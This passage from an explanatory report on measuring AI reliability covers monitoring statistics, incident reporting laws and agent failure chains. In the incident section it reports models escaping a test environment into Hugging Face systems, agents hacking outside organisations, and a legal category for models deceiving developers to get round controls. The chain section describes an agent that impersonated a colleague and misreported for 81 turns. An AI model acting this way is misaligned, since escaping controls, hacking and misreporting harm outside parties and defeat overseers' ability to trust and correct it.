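If one of these conditions fails, the hospital can sometimes still use the evidence. If portable scans rise to 50%, it can recalculate the weighted average, provided that the test included enough of them. If collapsed lungs become rarer but look the same, the measured sensitivity still holds, and the hospital can recalculate how many alarms will be correct. If the definition changes, radiologists have to relabel the old scans. If the software changes, the hospital has to run the new version on the old scans or on new ones. For a type of scanner that was not in the test, the hospital has no evidence until it collects some.

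Concept shift can occur while every listed condition still appears to hold, so the evidence also needs an expiry date. A hospital can base that date on how much harm it is willing to risk, since the test result alone doesn't determine it. Suppose the hospital sees 40 large collapsed lungs a month and fears that sensitivity could fall unnoticed from 95% to 85%, which would cause four extra misses a month. If it would accept at most 12 extra misses before finding out, it has to retest every three months. By then it will have seen about 120 new cases, enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 95%.

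The evidence should lapse at the expiry date or at the first sign that a condition no longer holds, whichever comes first, and somebody at the hospital has to watch for such signs. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in the sepsis model over five and a half months, but in 2020 the share of patients with an alert more than doubled within weeks, so a quarterly retest could have come too late. The hospital cannot detect every change itself, so if the provider runs the software on its own servers and can alter it without notice, the contract has to require the provider to announce each new version before it goes into use.

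## What can monitoring in use show?

A hospital that gives its test evidence an expiry date also has to watch for signs before then that the evidence no longer holds. *Monitoring* means measuring a system while people are using it. It can show that the system has become worse or that it was never as good as its tests suggested. How quickly it does so depends on how many cases the hospital checks, how soon it learns the right answers and whether it learns them for every kind of case.

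### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to set up a *post-market monitoring system*. The Act defines this as all the activities by which a provider collects and reviews experience from the use of its systems, to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the article's current wording. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness in Article 15. They must also write a monitoring plan, which makers of medical devices can combine with the plan that device law already requires.

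Article 72 does not specify how often to measure performance or how many cases to check. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the Digital Omnibus removed that requirement. The European Union argued that removing it would let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

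Article 26 separately requires deployers to monitor the system based on its instructions for use and to pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

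Article 26 takes effect on the same postponed dates as Article 15. The date for Article 72 is less clear. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of systems in regulated products. But the Digital Omnibus also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect before those dates.

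### Guidance in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, warned in draft guidance from January 2025 that an AI device's performance may degrade in use, and advised manufacturers to have a monitoring plan (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA had not finalised this guidance as of October 2026 but had made it a priority for the following 12 months. In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on how manufacturers can get planned updates authorised in advance. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises manufacturers to include monitoring protocols in their plans for these updates.

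The FDA is still working out how manufacturers should monitor AI-enabled medical devices. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the agency's September 2025 request for comments on topics such as metrics, data sources and triggers for reassessment. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the FDA made the request because existing test methods do not effectively predict how devices will behave in changing real-world conditions.

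In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that manufacturers may also have to monitor the general-purpose model underlying a device. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) emphasises that the paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that regulators have had no central way to track how these devices perform in use, and that a new FDA contract is meant to provide one.

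*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST's current document on the subject, describes problems with monitoring but does not set rules for it. It is based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It distinguishes six kinds of monitoring, including *functionality monitoring*, which checks whether a system still works as intended, and *operational monitoring*, which checks whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service. A system can run without interruption while its answers get worse, so uptime records cannot replace checks of its outputs. Workshop participants complained that they had no standards to follow and often did not know what to measure.

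### From logging to action

To monitor a system, the hospital first needs to *log* each input and output, the software version and settings, and what staff did next. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, point out that evidence nobody records at the time may be lost for good. They imagine two hospitals with identical diagnostic systems that are 94% accurate. The first introduced the system in a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a clinician overrides it and watches for changes in calibration. The second has only the accuracy figure, so it cannot show whether the system has improved care.

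Six months of logs may not be enough. An employer that screens job applicants with AI may need a year to find out how well the people it hired do their jobs, and by then it may have deleted the logs. The AI Act says that the retention period must suit the system's purpose, so this employer arguably has to keep them longer. For AI agents, Rao and colleagues report that a complete log is hard to assemble because the records are spread across a distributed system.

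The next step is *sampling*, because checking every output usually costs too much. Suppose the X-ray software reads 1,000 scans a day and flags 50 of them. Checking only the flagged scans would reveal the false alarms but none of the misses. If the hospital also checks a random 50 of the other 950 scans, each miss it finds there represents about 19 misses among the 950. The sample has to be random because the cases that staff bring forward tend to be unusual.

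Then the hospital has to *obtain the true outcomes*, which are often delayed, costly or unavailable, according to research that Rao and colleagues quote. If a radiologist needs five minutes per scan, checking 50 scans a day takes more than four hours. The hospital can then use the outcomes to *estimate performance* and compare it with the level it accepted before deployment.

If performance falls below a limit, somebody has to raise an alarm and act on it. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what to do once monitoring had found an anomaly. The hospital should therefore decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. For example, radiologists could read all scans in order of arrival until somebody finds the cause.

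### How long does it take to notice that errors have doubled?

Suppose the software's error rate rises overnight from 2% to 4%, and the hospital checks 50 randomly chosen outputs a day. It uses a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for an increase and gives a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed. It wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of checked cases it needs is approximately

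n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.04, n is about 390, which takes some eight days to collect. In practice, the hospital would raise the alarm if it found 13 or more errors among the 390 cases. It would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one.

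In those eight days, software that reads 1,000 scans a day makes about 160 more errors than before. If the true outcomes become known only after 30 days, the alarm comes after about 38 days and 760 extra errors. Checking more cases per day would shorten the eight days but not the 30-day wait for outcomes.

Other changes take longer to detect:

| What the hospital wants to detect | False alarms per test | Checked cases needed | Days at 50 a day |
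|---|---|---|---|
| A rise from 2% to 4% | 5% | 390 | 8 |
| A rise from 2% to 4% | 1% | 600 | 12 |
| A rise from 2% to 3% | 5% | 1,400 | 28 |
| A rise from 2% to 4% among a tenth of patients | 5% | 390 from that group | 78 |

The second row matters because the hospital repeats the test. A 5% test every eight days produces about two false alarms a year, and staff may stop taking them seriously. A 1% test every 12 days produces about one every three years. Testing many groups separately increases the number of false alarms.

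These figures also assume that all the checked cases come from after the change. If the change happens halfway through a batch of 390, the earlier cases will partly hide the rise. A *cumulative sum chart*, developed for factory inspection in the 1950s, avoids fixed batches by keeping a running score. In this example, the score goes up by 0.69 for each error and down by 0.02 for each correct output, but never falls below zero. At an error rate of 2%, it tends to stay near zero, and at 4% it tends to climb. The hospital raises the alarm when the score passes a limit. A lower limit gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

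### Changes in the inputs

Inputs are available immediately, so a hospital can monitor them without waiting for true outcomes. One common measure, which banks use for loan applicants, is the *population stability index*:

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i)

Here p_i is the share of inputs of type i in the test and q_i is their share in use. An index of 0 means the shares are the same, and by a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 is a major change. If scans from portable machines increase from 10% of the total in the test to 40% in use, the index is 0.54.

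For the X-ray software, which is less accurate on scans from portable machines, this change reduces accuracy from 95% to 89%. But if the software were 95% accurate on both kinds of scan, the index would still be 0.54 and accuracy would not change. A change in inputs reduces performance only if the system does worse on the inputs that have become more common. Large samples make it harder to tell whether a change matters, because even trivial differences can be statistically significant. With 30,000 patients a month, a six-month rise in average age usually would be.

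Monitoring inputs would not detect a fall in performance that happens while the inputs look the same, as can occur with concept shift. It would also miss faults that occur after the input, such as the provider changing the cut-off for an alert or a slow network delivering flags an hour late.

A quick signal can be ambiguous, as when sepsis alerts surged at US hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients with an alert rose from about 9% to 21%, which staff could see without knowing who had sepsis. But they would have needed true outcomes to tell whether the extra alerts were correct. The University of Michigan had to decide whether to pause its alerts more than a year before its own study of the model's accuracy appeared.

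### Outcomes that nobody sees

In many uses, the system's output determines whether anyone learns the true outcome. When a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, the bank doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. Suppose the model approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 240 of those approved (4%) default. The bank can't tell from this whether 10% or 40% of the 4,000 refused applicants would have defaulted. If 10% would have, the model turned away 3,600 people who would have repaid.

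The bank could find out by approving a random 200 of the 4,000 refused applicants. If 40 of them defaulted, it could estimate a default rate of 20% for the whole group, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The bank would lose money on those defaults, and some applicants would be left with debts they could not repay. If the bank assigns applications to its loan officers at random, it can also compare strict officers with lenient ones, but it would learn nothing from this about applicants whom every officer would refuse.

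The same problem can make a medical system look better than it is. Suppose the X-ray software flags 80 of 100 collapsed lungs, and doctors confirm all 80. If only 5 of the 20 missed cases come to light later, the hospital will record 80 successes out of 85 known cases, so the software's sensitivity will appear to be 94% when it is really 80%. Including more patients would not correct this figure, but randomly checking unflagged scans would, because the checks would also uncover misses that nobody would otherwise discover.

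### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome that people later use to judge it. Suppose a model raises an alert for 100 patients, of whom 60 would need intensive care if nobody intervened. If the alerts lead to early treatment that prevents this for half of the 60, only 30 will need it. The recorded share of correct alerts will then be 30% instead of 60%, so the model will look less accurate because its alerts led to effective treatment. If the provider retrains the model on these records, it may rate such patients as low risk and stop raising alerts for them.

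Acting on a prediction can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If police send more patrols to an area where a model predicts crime, they may record more offences there even if no more take place. Sepsis alerts can have the same effect if they prompt doctors to place the orders that later count as evidence of sepsis.

A hospital can separate a model's accuracy from its effect by withholding a random half of its alerts. In the intensive-care example, 60% of patients whose alerts were withheld would need intensive care, compared with 30% of patients whose alerts staff saw. The first figure measures the accuracy of the alerts, and the difference between the two measures their benefit. Withholding alerts is ethical only while doctors are unsure whether the alerts help. A hospital can also run a model silently before switching on its alerts, as one health system did with the new Epic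 sepsis model. A silent run does not affect outcomes, but it cannot show whether staff would respond to the alerts.

### Complaints and overrides

Complaints, user ratings and overrides cost much less than expert checks and arrive much sooner. But participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe warned that most users ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond may be the unhappy ones. A rise in complaints may mean that the hospital has made complaining easier. Patients whose collapsed lung was missed may never complain because they don't know about the error.

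Override rates depend on users as well as on the system. Suppose doctors override half of the software's wrong outputs and, by mistake, 3% of its right ones. With an error rate of 2%, they override 3.9% of all outputs. If the error rate doubles to 4% and busier doctors notice only a quarter of the errors, they still override 3.9%. The hospital would see a stable override rate even though three times as many errors were getting past the doctors.

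A hospital can still use signals such as overrides to decide where to look first. Twenty overrides in one afternoon, all on scans from the same machine, are a good reason to inspect that machine. To use the override rate as a measure of performance, the hospital would have to compare it regularly with the error rate in a random sample, because the relation between the two can change.

### What monitoring adds to tests

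Monitoring can answer questions that testing before release cannot, such as whether staff still respond to alerts after a year or how well the software performs on a scanner that did not exist when the provider tested it. It also provides system-level evidence, such as how long patients with a collapsed lung wait for a doctor. To attribute a shorter wait to the software, the hospital needs a comparison, because it may also have hired more doctors.

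Monitoring is no faster than testing at showing that rare failures are rare. A hospital that sees 40 large collapsed lungs a month would need more than six years to collect the 3,000 cases that the rule of three requires for a limit of one failure in 1,000. Fifty such hospitals could collect them in about six weeks, which is a good reason for the AI Act to make providers gather data from their deployers. But the hospitals have to use the same version of the software, and the combined failure rate could be low even if the software fails often at one hospital.

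None of these data exist when a hospital first decides whether to use a new system. That decision has to rest on tests, silent running and experience from other hospitals, to the extent that their patients and equipment are similar. The hospital can then start with one ward and use the results to decide about the next, but those results can't justify the risk to the first ward's patients.

A monitoring plan can still influence the first decision, because it limits how long a mistake goes unnoticed. With the plan in the example, the hospital can expect about 160 extra errors before it has a good chance of noticing that the error rate has doubled. It might accept those errors if each one means a radiologist reads a scan an hour late, but not if each one means a patient with a large collapsed lung goes home untreated.

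## What can incident reports show?

Incident reports bring together events from many organisations, including harms that nobody was monitoring for. A hospital that monitors its X-ray software, by contrast, learns only about its own patients. But a report exists only if somebody noticed the harm, connected it with an AI system and told someone else, so the number of reports depends on how people behave as well as on how often systems fail.

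### Two databases and three laws

The AI Incident Database is a public archive to which anyone can submit published sources, mostly press articles. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, but they do not decide whether the allegation is true.

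The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on news coverage, so it does not depend on submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service it uses processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, which led to harm; hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm; and unrelated events.

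The two databases treat near misses differently. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, Atherton and McGregor count it as a near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, they usually don't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The OECD's definition of a hazard makes no such exception. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that AI incidents still had no consensus definition in July 2025.

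Three laws make reporting compulsory for some companies. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

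- unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury;
- harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

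New York uses the same four, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act.

| | What counts | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Anyone, using published sources | None |
| OECD monitor | Events in the news that caused harm or plausibly could have | Nobody; software collects the articles | None |
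| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Frontier developers must; the public may | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
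| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | Frontier developers must; the public may | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers only an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms, so providers don't have to report near misses. According to Hunton, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 gave misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as examples of a possible incident or malfunction. A drop in accuracy that leads to none of the listed harms would still not be a serious incident.

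Like the monitoring duty in Article 72, Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026 but probably has little effect before December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. It therefore doesn't cover Article 73, which is in a different chapter.

Suppose the X-ray software misses a large collapsed lung and the patient dies. The death can enter both databases if a newspaper reports it. But Article 73 requires makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because EU device law has its own procedure for deaths and injuries. In California and New York, the death would not count as a critical safety incident. The death could therefore appear in two of the five sources, or in none if the press never hears of it.

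### Why a count is not a failure rate

The number of reports in a year is the product of three quantities:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported.

A reliability requirement concerns the second quantity, incidents per use. Calculating it from the number of reports requires the other two quantities.

Suppose reports about a system double from 30 to 60 in a year while its use triples from one million to three million cases. Reports per million uses fall by a third, from 30 to 20. If people reported 30% of incidents in the first year, there were 100 incidents. What happened in the second year depends on how many they reported then:

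| Share reported in the second year | Incidents in the second year | Incidents per million uses (100 in the first year) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 67 |
| 20% | 300 | 100 |
| 10% | 600 | 200 |

The same 60 reports are compatible with a system that became safer, stayed the same or became twice as dangerous. The counts are also small enough for chance to matter. Even if the share of incidents reported stayed constant, the 95% interval for the change in the rate would run from a 57% fall to a 3% rise.

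The share of harms reported is probably small, because a harm has to pass several filters to reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes these filters as a funnel. Somebody must recognise the harm as an AI failure, a record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the harm must fit the database's definition. As an invented example, if half of all harms passed the first filter, a fifth of those the second, half of those the third and 80% of those the fourth, the database would contain 4% of all harms. The real percentages are unknown.

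According to the same framework, the filters are also likely to let through dramatic, novel harms to well-resourced English-speaking consumers, such as a shocking chatbot answer that spreads on social media. Slow harms seldom get through. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependency or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.

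The share of incidents that are reported also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to compare incidents with use, describes two opposite effects in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports as use grows, but individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is much larger, but does not measure this. Figures that AI companies publish about misuse of their products have another bias, since a company that invests more in detection will find more misuse.

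Press attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage rises for some, falls for others and fluctuates for the rest. In a conference presentation, the OECD reported that the number of incidents was increasing but their share of AI-related news events was stable. This pattern would appear if the count mainly followed the amount of news about AI, but a real rise in harm could also produce it.

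A count can also change because of how the database is maintained. The OECD's monitor switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its earlier records. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging two entries for the same company can alter that company's total.

Incident totals are also an unreliable way to compare companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Both companies have very large numbers of users and get heavy press coverage, so they could have the highest totals even if their systems failed less often than those of smaller rivals.

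### Driverless cars, where the miles are known

Driverless cars come much closer to providing a real failure rate. Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, and the US road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes. Police and insurance records also make it possible to estimate how often human drivers crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarise the main comparisons:

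| Study | Miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% for crashes with a reported injury; 55% for crashes reported to the police |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | 92% for injury claims; 88% for property damage claims |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections |

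The 95% interval for the last figure runs from 87% to 99%. The insurance study recorded two injury claims where the human benchmark predicted about 26, so the interval for that reduction is roughly 72% to 99% if the claims are independent. Both intervals are too far from zero for chance to explain the results.

Waymo has an interest in the outcome, however. Kusano and colleagues, who wrote the two crash studies, work for Waymo, and Di Lillo's team combined staff from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Outsiders can check part of the work because the crash reports and mileage are public, but the results also depend on how the researchers built the human benchmark.

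Human drivers don't report every crash. Suppose they have ten minor crashes per million miles and report five to the police, while driverless cars have five and their operator reports them all. The recorded rates would be equal, although the driverless cars crash half as often. Kusano and colleagues therefore adjusted the human figures for under-reporting, as well as for types of vehicle and road. Too large an adjustment would make Waymo's cars look safer than they are compared with human drivers. Under-reporting affects injury crashes less, because people report them more often.

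The choice of human drivers for comparison also matters, because Waymo's cars are newer than the average car. When Di Lillo and colleagues compared them only with recent cars that have driver-assistance technology, the reductions were 90% for injury claims and 86% for property damage claims, almost the same as before. A fair comparison also needs similar streets, weather and times of day, and the result applies only to the cities where the cars drove.

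*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among crashes that occurred, so it doesn't need mileage data. This can show where driverless cars have difficulty, but not how often they crash. If collisions at intersections fall by 96% and rear-end collisions fall by half, rear-end collisions make up a larger share of the total even though they are rarer than before.

Fatal crashes remain too rare for a firm conclusion. Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, less than the 275 million without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that they match human drivers. At the human death rate they used, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average about two deaths in 200 million miles and have an 11% chance of recording none. At least one crash involving a Waymo car has been fatal. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco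 hit several vehicles waiting at traffic lights, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. With so few cases, the estimated death rate depends heavily on whether researchers include crashes like this one, in which the driverless car was standing still. The miles also come from many versions of the software, so the combined rate may not describe the current version.

### What a single incident can prove

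One well-documented incident is enough to disprove a claim that a failure cannot happen, even if we don't know how often the system was used without failing. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's precautions did not rule out such an escape, whatever its probability was.

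The case also shows that whether an incident must be reported depends on legal definitions. OpenAI disclosed the event to the EU's AI Office, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Under the Californian definition, a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than a billion dollars of damage counts only if the model deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

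Incidents can also reveal failures that no test looked for. Testers choose cases based on the dangers they have thought of, and users may bring problems the testers didn't anticipate. Once a report describes a new kind of failure, testers can write test cases for it and measure how often it occurs. The hospital could do this if another hospital reported that the X-ray software misread scans of patients with a particular implant.

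Most incident reports are system-level evidence, because they start from the harm and work back to its causes. Atherton and McGregor include a system's operators and workflow in their definition of an AI system. One of their examples is a chatbot authorised to change account credentials. A test of its answers might find nothing wrong, while an incident report could show that an impostor had persuaded it to hand over someone else's account. The fault might be the decision to give the chatbot that power.

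An incident report proves something only if it is accurate. Entries in the AI Incident Database are allegations, and later reporting sometimes overturns them, for example by showing that a supposed deepfake was genuine. Causes are difficult to classify even when the event certainly happened. In the study of incidents involving children, coders' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, below the 0.80 that Caban proposes for deployment decisions. The study presents its findings about failure types as provisional.

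### When there are no reports

A system with no reported incidents may be reliable, but it may also be little used, or its failures may go unnoticed. If a database contains 4% of incidents, as in the invented funnel, a system that causes ten incidents a year has about a 66% chance of having no incidents in the database for that year. The absence of reports is therefore very weak evidence that the system causes fewer than ten incidents a year.

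The rule of three can be adjusted for under-reporting, but only if the reporting rate is known. If 3,000 uses are all checked and none is a failure, the rule supports a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 uses. If the only evidence is user reports, and people report only 4% of failures, 3,000 uses without a report support a claim of at most one failure in 40 uses.

The absence of reports means more when failures are hard to overlook and somebody is obliged to look for them. A year without reports of a fatal airline crash is good evidence that there was none, because people would notice a missing airliner. A missed collapsed lung can easily go unreported, because the patient and the doctor may both blame the illness. Before the hospital treats a lack of reports as reassuring, it could check how many of the misses found in its random samples had also appeared in its incident log. If staff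 had reported only one of 20 such misses, the log would be a poor guide to how many occur.

### What makes reports usable in aviation and medicine

Airlines routinely record flights and passengers, so safety analysts can divide accidents by the amount of travel. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, which it attributes to decades of improving safety systems and training. A count of deaths alone would show much less improvement, because people fly far more now.

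In aviation, people also report near misses. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, rather than the regulator, runs the system, removes identifying details and publishes the accounts. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. These arrangements encourage people to describe mistakes of their own that they would have good reason to hide from an inspector. NASA still warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is, because they are voluntary.

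US rules require medical device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries, as well as malfunctions that would probably cause them if they happened again. The FDA cautions that these reports alone cannot establish how often an event occurs, because many events go unreported despite the requirement and nobody knows how often each device is used.

The new AI laws adopt some of these practices. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must investigate each serious incident and must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes before informing the authorities. This restriction resembles the ban on disturbing aircraft wreckage. Reports would be more useful if they also identified the system's exact version and settings, because, as Atherton and McGregor caution, a product with the same name in 2022 and 2026 may be technically quite different.

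California and New York keep reports confidential, as aviation does, but unlike aviation they do not publish the individual accounts. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the contents of California's reports through records requests, and even legislators' copies may have details removed as trade secrets. California will instead publish anonymised, combined information every year from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. A developer that wants to avoid a rival's mistake may learn little from such a summary.

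Neither state requires the report to include how much the model was used. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Unless the authorities get usage figures elsewhere, nobody will be able to calculate incident rates from the counts in their yearly summaries.

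## Do reliable outputs make a reliable system?

Incident reports trace a harm back to its causes, but a hospital choosing a system has to use figures about a model's outputs to predict what will happen to patients. The whole system may fail far more or far less often than the model, depending on how the steps, checks and people work together.

### Chains of steps

Suppose an agent arranges operations in 20 steps, such as finding a free theatre and checking the surgeon's calendar, and every step has to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all N steps succeed is

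pᴺ.

This is the formula for pass^k, with steps in place of repeated runs. At a 99% success rate per step, the agent completes 20-step tasks about 82% of the time and 100-step tasks about 37% of the time. To complete 99% of 20-step tasks, it would need a success rate of 99.95% per step.

Steps in real runs are rarely independent, but if each of the 20 steps succeeds in 99% of runs, the whole chain must succeed in at least 80%. Its success rate is 80% if no two steps ever fail in the same run, and 99% if all the failures occur in the same 1% of runs. When steps are dependent, the formula can therefore greatly underestimate the chain's success rate but can overestimate it only slightly.

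A bigger problem is that the 99% may not hold in real runs, because testers often measure a step by itself, with a short and correct input. In a long run the model also has to process everything that came before. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that its outputs become less reliable as this material builds up. If steps that succeed 99% of the time in isolation succeed only 97% of the time in real runs, the agent completes 54% of its 20-step tasks.

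The formula also assumes that a single wrong step ruins the task. An agent may instead notice and repair its mistake, or build on it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates, from a manual reading of failed runs, that earlier errors fed later ones in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Judging whether a step was correct was somewhat subjective.

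*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. In the paper's sample of 95 failed runs, the first error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation. Because the sample contains only failures, the study can't show how often agents catch their errors in time.

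Wang and colleagues also found a fault in the software surrounding the model. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others, and that software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Testing the model by itself would not reveal this fault.

Multiplying a model's confidence in each step doesn't give a reliable confidence for the whole task either. If a model is 95% confident in each of 20 steps and gets each right 99% of the time, multiplying its confidences gives 36%, although its true success rate is 82%. In experiments with chains of questions, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found calibration errors (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps, and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole runs when the step confidences were multiplied. A statistical model trained to combine the same confidences removed most of this error.

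### Checks that miss the same errors

A second check should have the opposite effect, because an error then has to get past both. Suppose two programs check an agent's bookings and each misses 5% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.25% of the errors. If the second program misses half of what the first one missed, the figure is 2.5%, ten times as high. In general, two checks that each miss a share m of the errors both miss

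m² + ρ × m(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A joint miss rate of 2.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

Misses are correlated whenever the checks share a cause of failure. Both programs may be error-prone on the same bookings, have learned from the same data or rely on the same outdated calendar. The second program may also receive the first one's verdict and adopt it. The problem is familiar in aviation. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) mentions an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the oil plugs in each. Having three engines protects against independent faults, but not against a maintenance mistake repeated on every engine.

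Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Replacing a model that checks another's answers with a more accurate one may therefore add less protection than the gain in accuracy suggests.

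These shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answers.

Some developers use a panel of judges to reduce such errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. Applying the same correction as for clustered test cases gives

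9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

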